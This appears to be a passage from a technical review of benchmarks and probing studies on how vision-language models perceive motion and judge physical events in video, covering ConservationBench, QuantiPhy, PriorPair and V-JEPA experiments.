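If Kelly and colleagues had put errors about positions, directions and paths in a separate category, perception would account for 42% of the errors instead of 73%. Gu and colleagues did separate such errors from recognition, which is one reason their figure for perception is only 12%.

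Recognising an object and measuring its motion are different tasks. A model can identify a ball from one clear frame, even if it places the ball 5 cm too far to the left. To measure the ball's motion, the model needs accurate positions, and errors of 5 cm were enough to hide the sliding block's deceleration completely. It also has to match the ball across frames and know how much time passed between them. A model can therefore correctly detect a ball, a ramp and a wall and still have no good estimate of whether the ball will reach the wall.

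Gao and colleagues found this contrast in a small set of tests based on real videos and images. All eight models named colours perfectly and shapes almost perfectly. They scored between 23.3% and 40.0% on the path an object took, where guessing gives 25%. In simulated scenes, the models did better when two objects differed more in speed or size, so they detected motion, but only roughly. They also tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones, which suggests that appearance affected their estimates of speed.

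Sun and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since GPT-5.5 usually chose a suitable formula but often failed to identify the right quantities.

The evidence against the perception account mostly rules out the narrow claim that models fail because they don't notice or recognise the objects. Models may still fail because they recognise the objects but measure their motion too coarsely. To test this, researchers would have to replace "Is there a ball?" with a question such as "How far did the ball move between these two frames?" and require an answer as precise as the prediction needs. If a model measured well but predicted badly, the failure would come after perception. Giving the model exact coordinates as text would make the test cleaner, because the model would not have to perceive the scene.

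## Do models lack physical expectations, or rely on them too much?

A model that measures motion only coarsely still has to give an answer, and it can fall back on its expectations. Chow and colleagues suggested that the models they tested on PhysBench lacked physical priors. Several later groups concluded that models' priors override what the video shows. Both can be right, since "prior" can mean physical knowledge, built-in structure or a default expectation. The later experiments mostly test default expectations, by comparing a model's answers when the usual thing happens with its answers when it doesn't.

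### How a default can outweigh the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine an expectation with new evidence. In its odds form,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one answer than under the other.

Suppose a model is shown a video of someone pouring juice from one glass into another and has to decide whether the amount stayed the same. It starts with odds of 19 to 1 on "unchanged", or 95%. The video then seems to show some juice left behind, which is five times as likely if the amount changed as if it didn't. The new odds are 19 × 1/5 = 3.8 to 1, or about 79%. The model still answers "unchanged", even though it gave the evidence its full weight.

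A strong default can be reasonable. If the amount stays the same in 19 out of 20 such videos, 79% is the right level of confidence. The default becomes a problem when unusual cases are common, as in a test where half the videos show a real change.

| Odds on "unchanged" before the video | Strength of the evidence for a change | Belief in "unchanged" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 79% |
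| 19 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 16% |
| 1 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17% |
| 3.8 to 1 | 1 to 1 (the model sees nothing useful) | 79% |

The models in the first and last rows both end at a belief of 79%, but for different reasons. The first has a very strong default and gets fairly good information from the video, while the last has a milder default and gets none. Hiding the video reveals the difference, because the first model's belief rises to 95% and the last model's stays at 79%. VLMs may not combine information in this way, but researchers can run the same test on them.

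### Amounts that really change

In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ConservationBench, from cases like the juice. Its tasks come from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how children learn that an amount can stay the same while its appearance changes. In the 192 basic videos, someone spreads out a row of coins, moves one of two equal straws, pours liquid into a glass of a different shape or reshapes a lump of playdough. Each video has a matched control in which the amount does change, because the person adds a coin, changes the length of an extendable straw, leaves some liquid in the first glass or keeps back some of the dough.

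Every question has three options: the two amounts are the same, one is larger, or the other is larger. The researchers combined five frame counts, three ways of choosing the frames and four wordings of the prompt, which gave 60 versions of each of the 384 videos. They put the resulting 23,040 questions to 112 VLMs, and six people answered a sample of the questions.

| | Amount unchanged | Amount changed | Both videos of a pair right |
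|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1-2-Plus | 0.7% | 51.5% | 0.3% |

Across all 112 models, those that did better on unchanged amounts tended to do worse on the controls (correlation −0.51). We would expect this if models differ largely in how readily they answer "same". The last two rows show the extremes. InternVL3.5-1B-MPO almost always answers "same", while InternVL-Chat-V1-2-Plus almost always answers that the amount changed and gets about half the controls right by guessing which amount is larger. Defaulting to "unchanged" is therefore common but not universal.

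Luo and colleagues compare the pair scores with a chance level of 33.3%, which only three models beat. But a model that guesses separately on each video would get both right one time in nine, or 11%, and 27 of the 112 models beat that level.

The best models do respond to the video. GPT-5 answered "same" for 91.5% of the unchanged amounts, but for at most 64.2% of the controls, where the amounts did change. It got the other 35.8% of the controls right, so it noticed some of the changes, but too few.

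Poor motion perception cannot explain all of these errors, because the last frame is enough to compare the coins or the straws. The coin controls only required recognising that one row had more coins, yet Cosmos Reason, an Nvidia model with extra training on physical common sense, got 0.3% of them right, where guessing gives 33%. Showing models more frames made no reliable difference.

Larger models seem to be somewhat better at telling changed amounts from unchanged ones. They did better than smaller models on the controls and about as well on the unchanged amounts. If they had just been more likely to answer "changed", they would have done worse on the unchanged amounts.

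Luo and colleagues also examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the model wrongly answered "same", it was more confident and gave more weight to the first frame than when it correctly answered that the amount had changed. Both findings fit a strong default to "same", but they come from one model, and the weight given to a frame doesn't prove that the frame caused the answer.

### What models answer without the video

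Luo and colleagues measured the default directly by hiding the videos from 62 of the models. When the researchers replaced every frame with a plain white image, the models kept 85.7% of their earlier "same" answers and switched to "same" in more than 70% of the cases where they had answered "more" or "less". When the models received only text, they kept 73.7% of their "same" answers and switched to "same" in just under 70% of the other cases.

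With the real videos, these models answered "same" for about 60% of the unchanged amounts. Combining the figures gives roughly 81% "same" answers with white images and 72% with text alone. The white-image figure probably overstates the default, since identical white images do show that nothing changed. The text-only figure corresponds to odds of about 2.5 to 1, well below the 19 to 1 in the juice example, although individual models differ widely from this average.

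More surprisingly, models were less likely to answer "same" when they saw a real video of an unchanged amount than when they saw no video. An overly strong default towards "same" cannot explain this alone, because it would have pushed them towards the right answer. They must also have misread the videos. They may have taken a higher level in a narrower glass for more liquid, as young children do in Piaget's tasks. Misreading can also lead models to answer "same" wrongly. In one control, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the liquid levels in the two glasses and judged them roughly equal, without considering that some liquid had stayed behind.

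QuantiPhy's numerical answers make it easier to tell whether a model is measuring from the video or answering from memory. Li and colleagues tested each model on 161 of the 3,355 questions with the video, without it, and with the video but a false value for the quantity stated in the question.

| Model | Video and true value | True value, no video | Video and altered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
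| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

Li and colleagues describe most of the losses without video as modest, but the losses vary widely. Grok 4.1 lost only 3 points, so the video added little. ChatGPT-5.1 lost 17, so the video did help it. ChatGPT-5 did much better without the video, which is hard to explain by a default alone and suggests something went wrong when it processed the frames.

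An example with a yellow car shows how a model can score points without being given the video. The question gave the car's length as 5.67 m. GPT-5.1 estimated its width at 1.8 m (the true width was 2.43 m) and scored 0.7 out of 1. It estimated the speed at 12 m/s (the true speed was 5.07 m/s) and scored 0. Cars vary much less in width than in speed, so memory helps much more with estimating width.

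### When the inputs disagree

A model that can answer questions about a video without seeing it may still use the video when it is available. *ChronoPhyBench* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about real videos. Gemini wrote most of the questions, and people corrected them. GPT-5.4 answered 98.2% of the ordinary questions correctly with the video and 95.0% without it. Scores this high without the video probably reflect language shortcuts as well as knowledge of physics.

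The researchers then changed the text to contradict the video. For example, the text might describe a train as moving right to left when the video shows it moving left to right.

| Model | Ordinary text | No video | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.4% | 93.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 90.0% | 48.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 90.1% | 85.2% | 44.0% |

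GPT-5.4 hardly needed the video to answer the ordinary questions, yet it rarely followed text that contradicted the video. A high score without the video therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the video when given one. The open models often followed the contradictory text.

These errors are weak evidence about the models' physical expectations, though. Trains move left as often as right, so no default expectation favours the wrong answer. The models relied more on the user's text than on the video.

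In QuantiPhy, the text conflicts with what the model knows about the world. Li and colleagues multiplied the stated value, and therefore the correct answer, by factors from 0.001 to 700. Scores fell by between 13% and 77%, and they concluded that the models' answers stayed close to realistic sizes and speeds.

That can't be true of all the answers. A model that ignored the altered value and always gave the answer that was correct before the change would average about 1 out of 100. When the value is five times as large, its answer would be 80% too low, which meets only the loosest of the ten tolerances, and it would score zero for the other nine factors. The models in the table scored between 15 and 34, so they must have followed the altered value in a fair number of cases.

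One of the researchers' own examples supports this. They told GPT-5.1 that the yellow car was 5,670 m long. It said this was unusually large, then gave the width as 2,268 m instead of the correct 2,430 m. Li and colleagues say that the model effectively abandoned both the video and the stated number. But 2,268 is exactly 0.4 times 5,670, so the model used the stated length and took only the typical proportions of a car from memory. A car length of more than five kilometres also looks like a typing error, so a careful person might hesitate too.

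"Language priors" is therefore too broad a label for these failures. In one test, the models' answers followed a false but plausible statement instead of the video. In the other, a statement influenced their answers less because it was implausible.

### Does a weaker default make a model more accurate?

If a default keeps a model from the right answer, weakening that default should help. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Priors to Perception*, tried this with PriorPair, a set of 828 pairs of videos that average four seconds. The videos in each pair show similar scenes, but the expected event happens in only one. In some pairs, the other video breaks a law of physics, such as by showing a campfire burning underwater. In the rest, it shows something possible but surprising, such as a ball rolling past a row of dominoes without touching them or a hammer striking glass without breaking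 it. The researchers made the unexpected versions by editing real videos or using AI video generators.

The model must judge whether the video is physically possible for the first kind of pair, and whether the expected event happened for the second. InternVL2.5-8B was right on 98.8% of the expected videos and 13.1% of the unexpected ones, and VideoLLaMA3-7B scored about the same. The best model without extra training, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both videos right in 32.7% of the test pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

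Zhao and colleagues call this pattern "semantic prior dominance", meaning that an expectation about the scene overrides what is visible. They stress that models explain away violations they have correctly described, which did happen, but the numbers are small. Of the 127 test videos that break a law of physics, InternVL2.5-8B correctly described the decisive fact in only nine, and judged six of those nine to be possible. It never reported the decisive fact in the other 118, so the test can't show whether the expectation suppressed that fact or the model never detected it. The model correctly described what happened in 15 of the 41 surprising but possible videos, and misjudged only one of those 15.

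#### The training method

The researchers then trained both models on 660 of the pairs with a method they call PhyAR. Each model learns to write down what it observes, explain it in physical terms, and then give a verdict. Both videos in a pair contribute to the same parameter update, so that the training emphasises the difference between them.

InternVL2.5-8B's score on the 168 test pairs rose from 13.1% to 45.8%. Ordinary training on the same videos reached 29.2%, so about half the gain came from the data and half from the method. Matching each video with a random one from the same category, instead of its true partner, gave 42.9%, a difference of five pairs that could be chance.

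#### A weaker lean or better discrimination?

The pair score could rise because a model got better at telling the two videos apart, or because it became readier to report something unusual. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, estimates the two separately. Let H be the share of unexpected videos that a model correctly identifies and F the share of expected videos that it wrongly calls unexpected. Then

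d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that can't tell the videos apart has a d′ of 0, however strongly it leans one way. The table applies this to PriorPair and to IntPhys 2, on which Zhao and colleagues tested the same models without further training.

| Model and test | | Expected or possible videos right | Unexpected or impossible videos right | d′ |
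|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, PriorPair | before training | 98.8% | 13.1% | 1.14 |
| | after training | 92.3% | 50.6% | 1.44 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, PriorPair | before training | 97.6% | 14.9% | 0.94 |
| | after training | 84.5% | 51.2% | 1.05 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, IntPhys 2 | before training | 93.5% | 6.9% | 0.03 |
| | after training | 45.5% | 56.7% | 0.05 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, IntPhys 2 | before training | 80.2% | 17.8% | −0.07 |
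| | after training | 54.7% | 49.8% | 0.11 |

Before training, both models could already tell the PriorPair videos apart to some extent, but a bias towards one answer lowered their accuracy. A model with a d′ of 1.14 and no bias would judge about 72% of single videos correctly. InternVL2.5-8B judged 56% correctly before training and 71% afterwards, and a weaker bias is enough to account for nearly all of that gain. The small rises in d′ could be chance, particularly because the two models made only two and four errors on the expected videos before training.

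On IntPhys 2, training almost eliminated the models' bias towards answering "possible", but accuracy stayed close to 50%. The models had defaulted to "possible" because they could not judge the videos, so they had no useful evidence for that default to override.

The contrast between the two tests may partly come from how the researchers made the videos. Editing and AI generation can leave small visual traces in the unexpected version, and a model could learn to detect these traces instead of judging the physics. Experts checked PriorPair for them, but they can't rule out traces that people don't notice. In IntPhys 2, the possible and impossible videos all come from the same rendering software, so a model can't use such traces to tell them apart.

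### Knowing the physics but not applying it to the scene

The two diagnoses can both be true if models have physical knowledge in words and strong defaults, but lack expectations based on the measured state of a particular scene. Such a model can state that friction slows a sliding block, and predicts by default that blocks stop, but doesn't calculate from this block's positions that it will stop at 2.5 m. We would expect it to do well on written physics questions and typical videos, and to err towards the typical answer when a video is unusual.

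The clearest example comes from a simulated video in QuantiPhy, in which a basketball accelerates at only about 1.2 m/s². GPT-5.1 gave the acceleration as 9.8 m/s² and the speed after 1.5 seconds as 14.7 m/s (9.8 × 1.5). The true speed was about 1 m/s. The model's formula is right for an object that falls freely from rest on Earth, but neither number came from the video. Li and colleagues picked this case by hand from repeated runs, so it shows that the error occurs but not how often.

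In a similar case, Zhao and colleagues trained VideoLLaMA3 on written physics questions, then showed it a ball missing a row of dominoes. The training made its answer worse, because the model now used correct physical concepts to describe a collision that had not happened. Yet when asked about a single frame, it identified the gap between the ball and the dominoes. In this example at least, the model could apply the concepts and detect the gap, but did not combine the two.

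Some errors on *ChronoPhyBench* also fit this pattern. In one task, a model sees the start of an event and picks the frame that comes next. In a scene with a hairdryer and a piece of paper, one model skipped the frame in which the paper begins to flutter and chose one in which it has already blown far away. The model correctly predicted that the hairdryer would blow the paper away, but not how far the paper would have moved by the next frame.

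The strongest models do much better on this task. GPT-5.5 chose the correct frame out of six 70.5% of the time, where guessing gives 16.7%. Part of this may come from comparing pictures, since the next frame usually looks most like the last one shown. Putting four later frames in order is harder to do by resemblance, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.5% on that task, against 4.2% for guessing. Zhu and colleagues give no human scores, so it isn't clear how much room for improvement is left.

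#### Textbook laws in simple scenes

*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply three laws from school physics by asking which way a hanging object will turn, which side of a lever will sink, and what happens to an object when someone pulls away the paper underneath it. GPT-5 scored 70% on centre of mass, 76% on levers and 78% on Newton's first law. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50%, 67% and 33%. The test had only 122 questions in total, so differences of 10 points mean little.

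The lever questions show how a model can know a law and still fail. A lever tips towards the side with the larger torque, which is proportional to mass times distance from the pivot. With 200 g at 30 cm on the left and 300 g at 15 cm on the right, the left side sinks, because 6,000 is more than 4,500. A model can get this wrong by expecting the heavier side to sink by default, or by misreading a label. Mak and colleagues mainly describe errors of reading and incomplete reasoning, such as misreading small mass labels or comparing two masses without checking that both objects were on the lever.

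Mak and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial cues, but *PhysicsMind* has no matched controls or blank images that would isolate a default answer. One result hints at a default. On the 20 questions about where an object ends up when someone pulls the paper out from under it, 8 of the 22 models scored exactly 40%. They would get this score if they always gave the textbook answer, that the object stays where it is, and that answer was right in 8 of the 20 cases. This is only a guess, because *PhysicsMind* doesn't list individual answers.

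#### Results that do not fit

If defaults were overriding good measurements, models should improve when they have to measure first. Li and colleagues split the QuantiPhy questions into four steps, in which the model measured the known object in pixels, worked out the scale, measured the target in pixels, and converted the result to real units. Only 3 of 21 models improved, and ChatGPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 27.7. Most models could not carry out the steps reliably, so early mistakes carried through to the final answer. For these models, the defaults may have been more accurate than their measurements. This supports the idea that expectations are not tied to measurements, but it counts against blaming the defaults for the failure.

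A result from ConservationBench is harder to reconcile with the idea that models know the physics and struggle only to connect it to the video. If that were so, a description in words should help. Luo and colleagues gave 12 models detailed captions instead of the videos, and the models were right only 1.4% of the time when the volume of liquid was unchanged, but 79.8% of the time when it had changed. For coins the pattern was reversed, with about 78% correct on unchanged quantities and 6% on changed ones.

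The lean towards "unchanged" is therefore not a fixed expectation about the world. A caption about pouring seems to push models towards "changed", but other wording can push them back towards "unchanged". When the prompt included an explanation that conservation means quantities stay the same despite a change in appearance, the models were right on 68.1% of the unchanged volumes and 12.8% of the changed ones.

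Luo and colleagues take the caption result as evidence that the models' reasoning is at fault, not only their vision. They may be right, but the captions weaken that evidence because another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote them, and it got only 22% of the controls right when it saw the videos. Human reviewers checked the captions, but an accurate caption can still omit whether all the liquid left the first glass. Exact amounts in the text, such as 200 ml poured and 0 ml left behind, would make a fairer test.

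None of these experiments compares models that differ only in built-in structure, so they can't show whether a mechanism for tracking objects and amounts would give models the scene-specific expectations they seem to lack.

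## Does the language model fail to use what the vision encoder contains?

A VLM can hold information about a motion in its internal vectors and still answer wrongly, because that information doesn't affect the words it writes. Lee and colleagues found with probes that this seems to happen in LLaVA-Video with the direction of moving shapes.

### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers collect videos with known answers, such as whether a ball rolls left or right. They run each video through the model without changing the model and save the vectors from one point, such as the vision encoder's output. They then train a classifier to predict the answer from the vectors, using most of the videos, and test it on the rest.

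The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + b

A positive score means "right" and a negative one "left". Suppose v₃ is 0.8 whenever the ball rolls right and −0.8 whenever it rolls left. The probe learns a large positive weight for v₃ and classifies every video correctly. But the language model has its own weights, and if those applied to v₃ are zero, changing v₃ from −0.8 to 0.8 doesn't change the model's answer. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

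Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason, since they learn any cue that correlates with the answer. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of VLMs for driving, notes that a probe for a car's future speed may just be reading its current speed, which is usually close to the future speed.

Results also depend on the type of probe. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, tested three types on pairs of possible and impossible videos from Minimal Video Pairs. With vectors from the video encoder V-JEPA, a linear probe got 47.5% of the pairs right, where guessing gives 25%. A small neural network got 87.7%, and a probe that can compare different moments of the video got 95.0%. A poor result from a simple probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing, though a powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself.

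To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the answer changes.

### Motion that does not reach the answer

Two studies traced motion information from the vision encoder to the answer. Lee and colleagues used single shapes moving in one of four directions. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a model on videos that show two copies of a clip at once, where the question is whether one copy plays faster than, slower than or at the same speed as the other. The model joins V-JEPA 2.1 to a small language model, trained in the usual way on captions and questions.

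| Where the information was measured | Direction, LLaVA-Video-7B (guessing: 25%) | Speed, V-JEPA-based VLM (guessing: 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| Probe on the projector | 96.5% | 83.5% |
| Probe inside the language model, where it produces the answer | 95.3% | 47–54% |
| The model's own answer | 27.6% | 33.7% |

In both models, the information passes through the projector almost intact. LLaVA-Video still has the direction at the point where it produces its answer, but doesn't connect it to the right option. In the V-JEPA-based model, a linear probe recovers much less information about speed at that point. That model gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed version 89% of the time.

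Further training confirms that the encoders had supplied enough information about motion. Both groups left the vision encoder unchanged and trained the rest of the system on questions that require attention to motion. Accuracy rose to 99.7% for LLaVA-Video on simple shapes and to 92.8% for Kim and colleagues' model on speed questions.

Ordinary training rarely includes questions that depend on direction. Lee and colleagues estimate that they make up at most 0.91% of the examples in LLaVA-Video's video training set. A model can learn to answer the rest without using the information about direction in its vectors.

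Both groups also changed the vectors directly. After the extra training, Kim and colleagues removed eight components that carried information about speed. Accuracy on new combinations of speeds fell from 98.9% to 65.7%, while removing random components of the same total strength lowered it only to 97.2%. The trained model therefore uses the speed components, but not exclusively, because removing them lowered accuracy on new speed ratios only from 98.7% to 91.5%.

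Lee and colleagues instead strengthened the direction signal in their trained model's vectors. This signal was weaker when real objects moved across real backgrounds, and the model's accuracy on those videos was only 61.0%. Restoring the signal's strength raised accuracy by 15.5 points, which shows that the signal can change the model's answer. However, the researchers used the correct answer to choose which direction to strengthen, so they partly gave the model the answer. The same fix could not be applied without knowing the correct answer.

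The encoder can also be the weak point. When Kim and colleagues replaced V-JEPA with SigLIP, which encodes each frame separately, a linear probe identified the speed correctly only 36.4% of the time. Training on the motion questions eventually brought the SigLIP version to 55.7%, so SigLIP's vectors evidently held more information than the linear probe could find. The same training brought the V-JEPA version to 98.7%.

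### Possible and impossible events

Direction and speed are kinematics, and a model can read them correctly without understanding why an object moves as it does. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) looked for information closer to physics, which was whether an event is possible. The study used IntPhys 2 and GRASP, a set of simulated videos with two levels. Level 1 covers basic properties such as colour, shape and movement. Level 2 has 4,096 videos of 16 kinds of scene, and half of the videos show impossible events. In one scene, a dropped ball either falls to the floor or stops in mid-air.

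The researchers tested three sizes each of InternVL 2.5, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, plus Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. None averaged above 54% on the intuitive-physics tests, where guessing gives 50%. People score about 80% on GRASP.

Ballout and colleagues then trained probes on the nine open models at three places: before the projector, after it, and at the last layer of the language model. They repeated the last-layer measurement with a detailed prompt that described what a possible and an impossible event would look like. Each probe was a small neural network that received one vector per video and was trained on 80% of the videos.

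| Test | Models' own answers | Probes on the vision encoder | Probes on the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP Level 1, shape and movement | Up to 99–100% | 100% | 100% |
| GRASP Level 2 | At most 54% | Up to 85.0% | Lower than on the vision encoder in all nine models |
| IntPhys 2 | About 52% at best | Chance | Chance |

The gap between the vision encoder and the language model appears only on Level 2, the middle level of difficulty. Every probe succeeded on Level 1 and none did on IntPhys 2, so the IntPhys 2 results give no sign of information that the language model could have used. On Level 2, the vision probes reached 85.0% for the largest InternVL, 80.2% for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision and 70.8% for the middle Qwen. The projector usually lowered the probe's accuracy, but raised it in two of the three InternVL models.

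Ballout and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the link between vision and language. This is plausible for GRASP, but an 85% probe score is weaker evidence of physical understanding than it looks. The probe was trained on more than 3,000 labelled videos of the same 16 scenes. It could learn that a ball high up in the last frames of one scene means "impossible" without any general idea of gravity. LLaVA-OneVision encodes frames one at a time, and the researchers averaged the vectors over the whole video, so its vision probes would receive the same input if the video ran backwards and could not have used the order of events. Training a probe on 15 scenes and testing it on the sixteenth would show whether what it learned applies to a new scene.

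The chance-level result on IntPhys 2 is also not conclusive, because only about 800 videos were available for training and 100 for testing. Punzo and colleagues found a clear signal in the same videos, although they used different encoders and some of their probes could compare different moments in a video.

#### Wrong answers from a skewed output

Comparing a probe with a model's own answers can also mislead when the model favours one answer, as on PriorPair, because this bias can hide some ability to tell the videos apart. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that if correcting for the bias removes the gap between the probe and the answers, the gap is no evidence of a deeper failure. Ballout and colleagues don't report such a correction, so part of the difference between 54% and 85% may come from biased answers. Their comparison of vision probes with language probes avoids this problem because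 neither relies on the model's output.

In one of their Level 1 results, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy at identifying the direction of a rolling ball depended heavily on how it answered. Accuracy was 99.4% when the researchers compared the scores the model gave to the possible answers, 52.5% when it wrote its answer freely, and 41.7% when it had to describe the video first. The vision encoder received the same videos each time, so it cannot have caused the drop.

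#### Does the language model lose information or refine it?

Other studies disagree on what happens inside the language model. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could tell whether a video was running forward or backward with 73.1% accuracy from the vision encoder, but only 53.0% from the last layer of the language model. The paper acknowledges that a more flexible probe might still have found the signal in that layer.

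*Speed in the Blind Spot* found different patterns across six models. In the Qwen and Cosmos models, speed was already fairly easy to read from the vision encoder's output. In InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-Video, it became easier to read inside the language model. Speed was often easiest to read some way before the language model's last layer, so probing only that layer, as *Pixels to Principles* did, can make the language model look worse than it is.

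Language models can even improve on the visual information they receive, as *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found for outlining objects and matching points between images. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual vectors in three VLMs and found that the language model could largely make up for it. Both results concern still images, where training gives the language model far more practice than it gets with motion. A general inability to use visual information therefore seems unlikely. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that open VLMs often fail to use information about motion that their training never required. Nobody outside the companies can probe closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so we don't know whether the same applies to them.

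### Encoders trained to predict video

Developers can start with an encoder that represents motion better, instead of training the language model to use motion. Meta's V-JEPA learns from video without captions. During training, the software hides part of a video, and a separate predictor network estimates the encoder's vectors for the hidden part from the rest. The predictor doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable detail such as the flicker of leaves.

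The predictor also makes a violation-of-expectation test possible without any probe. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave V-JEPA the beginning of a video and measured

surprise = distance between the predicted vectors and the actual vectors of the next frames

If a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, the actual vectors should differ from the prediction. For each pair of matched videos, the researchers counted the one with the larger difference as V-JEPA's choice for the impossible video. V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs in IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel, a set of real videos. The two VLMs, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks when asked which video was impossible.

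The averages combine very different results. On GRASP, a version of V-JEPA was right 98.1% of the time about whether an object has enough support, 74.9% about gravity and 62.0% about inertia. On solidity and collisions, where one object acts on another and forces matter most, it did no better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate was too low or that such interactions were too rare in the training videos.

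Garrido and colleagues also found that training on 128 hours of different videos was enough to reach accuracy above 70% on every property in IntPhys. They argue that a system can acquire intuitive physics through a general learning method, without hardwired knowledge of objects.

A later experiment casts doubt on the 98%. An object that vanishes breaks the laws of physics, but it also produces an unusual pattern of moving pixels, and V-JEPA might react only to the pattern. To test this, *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) mirrored the videos, turned them upside down or played them backwards. Mirroring a video keeps it physically possible, but the other changes can make it impossible, for example by showing a ball that falls upwards. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for the upside-down and reversed videos but not for the mirrored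 ones, as it should. The opposite happened on IntPhys, the benchmark on which V-JEPA scored 98%.

#### What the layers contain

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the early layers could not tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos. About a third of the way through the encoder, accuracy jumped from around 50% to between 85% and 95%, then declined towards the output. A VLM that takes only the encoder's final vectors may therefore receive a weaker signal than the middle layers contain.

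The jump may be less sharp than this suggests. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a follow-up, found that accuracy peaked at 70.1% at layer 5 but was already 69.8% at layer 0.

Joseph and colleagues also tested whether the encoder uses what the probes found. Around the point of the jump, some parts of V-JEPA 2 mainly compare neighbouring moments and places. When the researchers blocked comparisons between neighbouring moments, accuracy at telling possible videos from impossible ones fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at labelling still images fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. The encoder therefore relies on these comparisons to judge whether an event is physically possible, but hardly needs them for recognition.

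V-JEPA 2 does not appear to work like a physics engine, which stores each object's position and velocity and reuses them for every calculation. The components that carry direction of motion barely overlap with those that separate possible from impossible events. Acceleration can be read out as early in the network as velocity, and there is no sign that the encoder computes it from velocity. However, the impossible events in IntPhys mostly involve objects that vanish or change shape, which a system can detect without knowing which way anything moves. A test with collisions might have revealed more overlap.

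### Equal accuracy, different errors

People seem to predict physical events by running a rough simulation forward, and a probe's accuracy can't show whether an encoder supports anything similar. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li and colleagues trained probes on about 8,000 Physion clips, then compared the probes' answers with people's, clip by clip, on 1,200 others that had each been judged by about 100 people. V-JEPA 2 with a probe nearly matched people's accuracy, but the majority answers differed on 26.4% of the clips. If their errors were independent, they would differ on about 39%, so they share some difficulties.

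| Scenario | V-JEPA 2 | DINOv2 (encodes single images) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| Collisions | 83.8% | 70.6% | 80.3% |
| Dropped objects | 69.7% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 57.5% | 68.7% |
| All eight scenarios | 73.2% | 66.9% | 74.2% |

V-JEPA 2 trails people by 10.5 points on dominoes. The task suits forward simulation, because predicting whether the last domino will fall requires following a chain of events that the clip doesn't show, and one space that is too wide changes the outcome. Yet V-JEPA 2 does no better on it than DINOv2, which processes one frame at a time, so learning from video brought no visible benefit here. V-JEPA 2 trails people by even more on rolling and sliding objects, at 11.8 points, but Li and colleagues caution that some of those clips depend on how the software drew the scene.

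They suggest that the models rely on regularities in the visible scene instead of simulating what happens next. The dominoes fit this account, but the linked objects are harder to explain. Li and colleagues describe the linked-objects task as geometric, which should suit an image encoder, yet DINOv2 trails V-JEPA 2 by the most on this task.

Their other evidence is suggestive at best. The majority answers of people and V-JEPA 2 differed on 10.5% of the clips where the objects touched before the clip stopped, and on 26.8% of the clips that required a prediction. But the first figure comes from about 38 clips, so it amounts to four disagreements.

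The test also leaves out V-JEPA 2's predictor. The probes read the encoder's vectors for the visible frames, and nobody ran the predictor forward to the moment of contact. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model might contain something like a simulation that their method doesn't reach. Their results show that an encoder can support human-level accuracy without human-like answers, but they don't show that the model is incapable of simulation.

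### What a predictive encoder adds to a VLM

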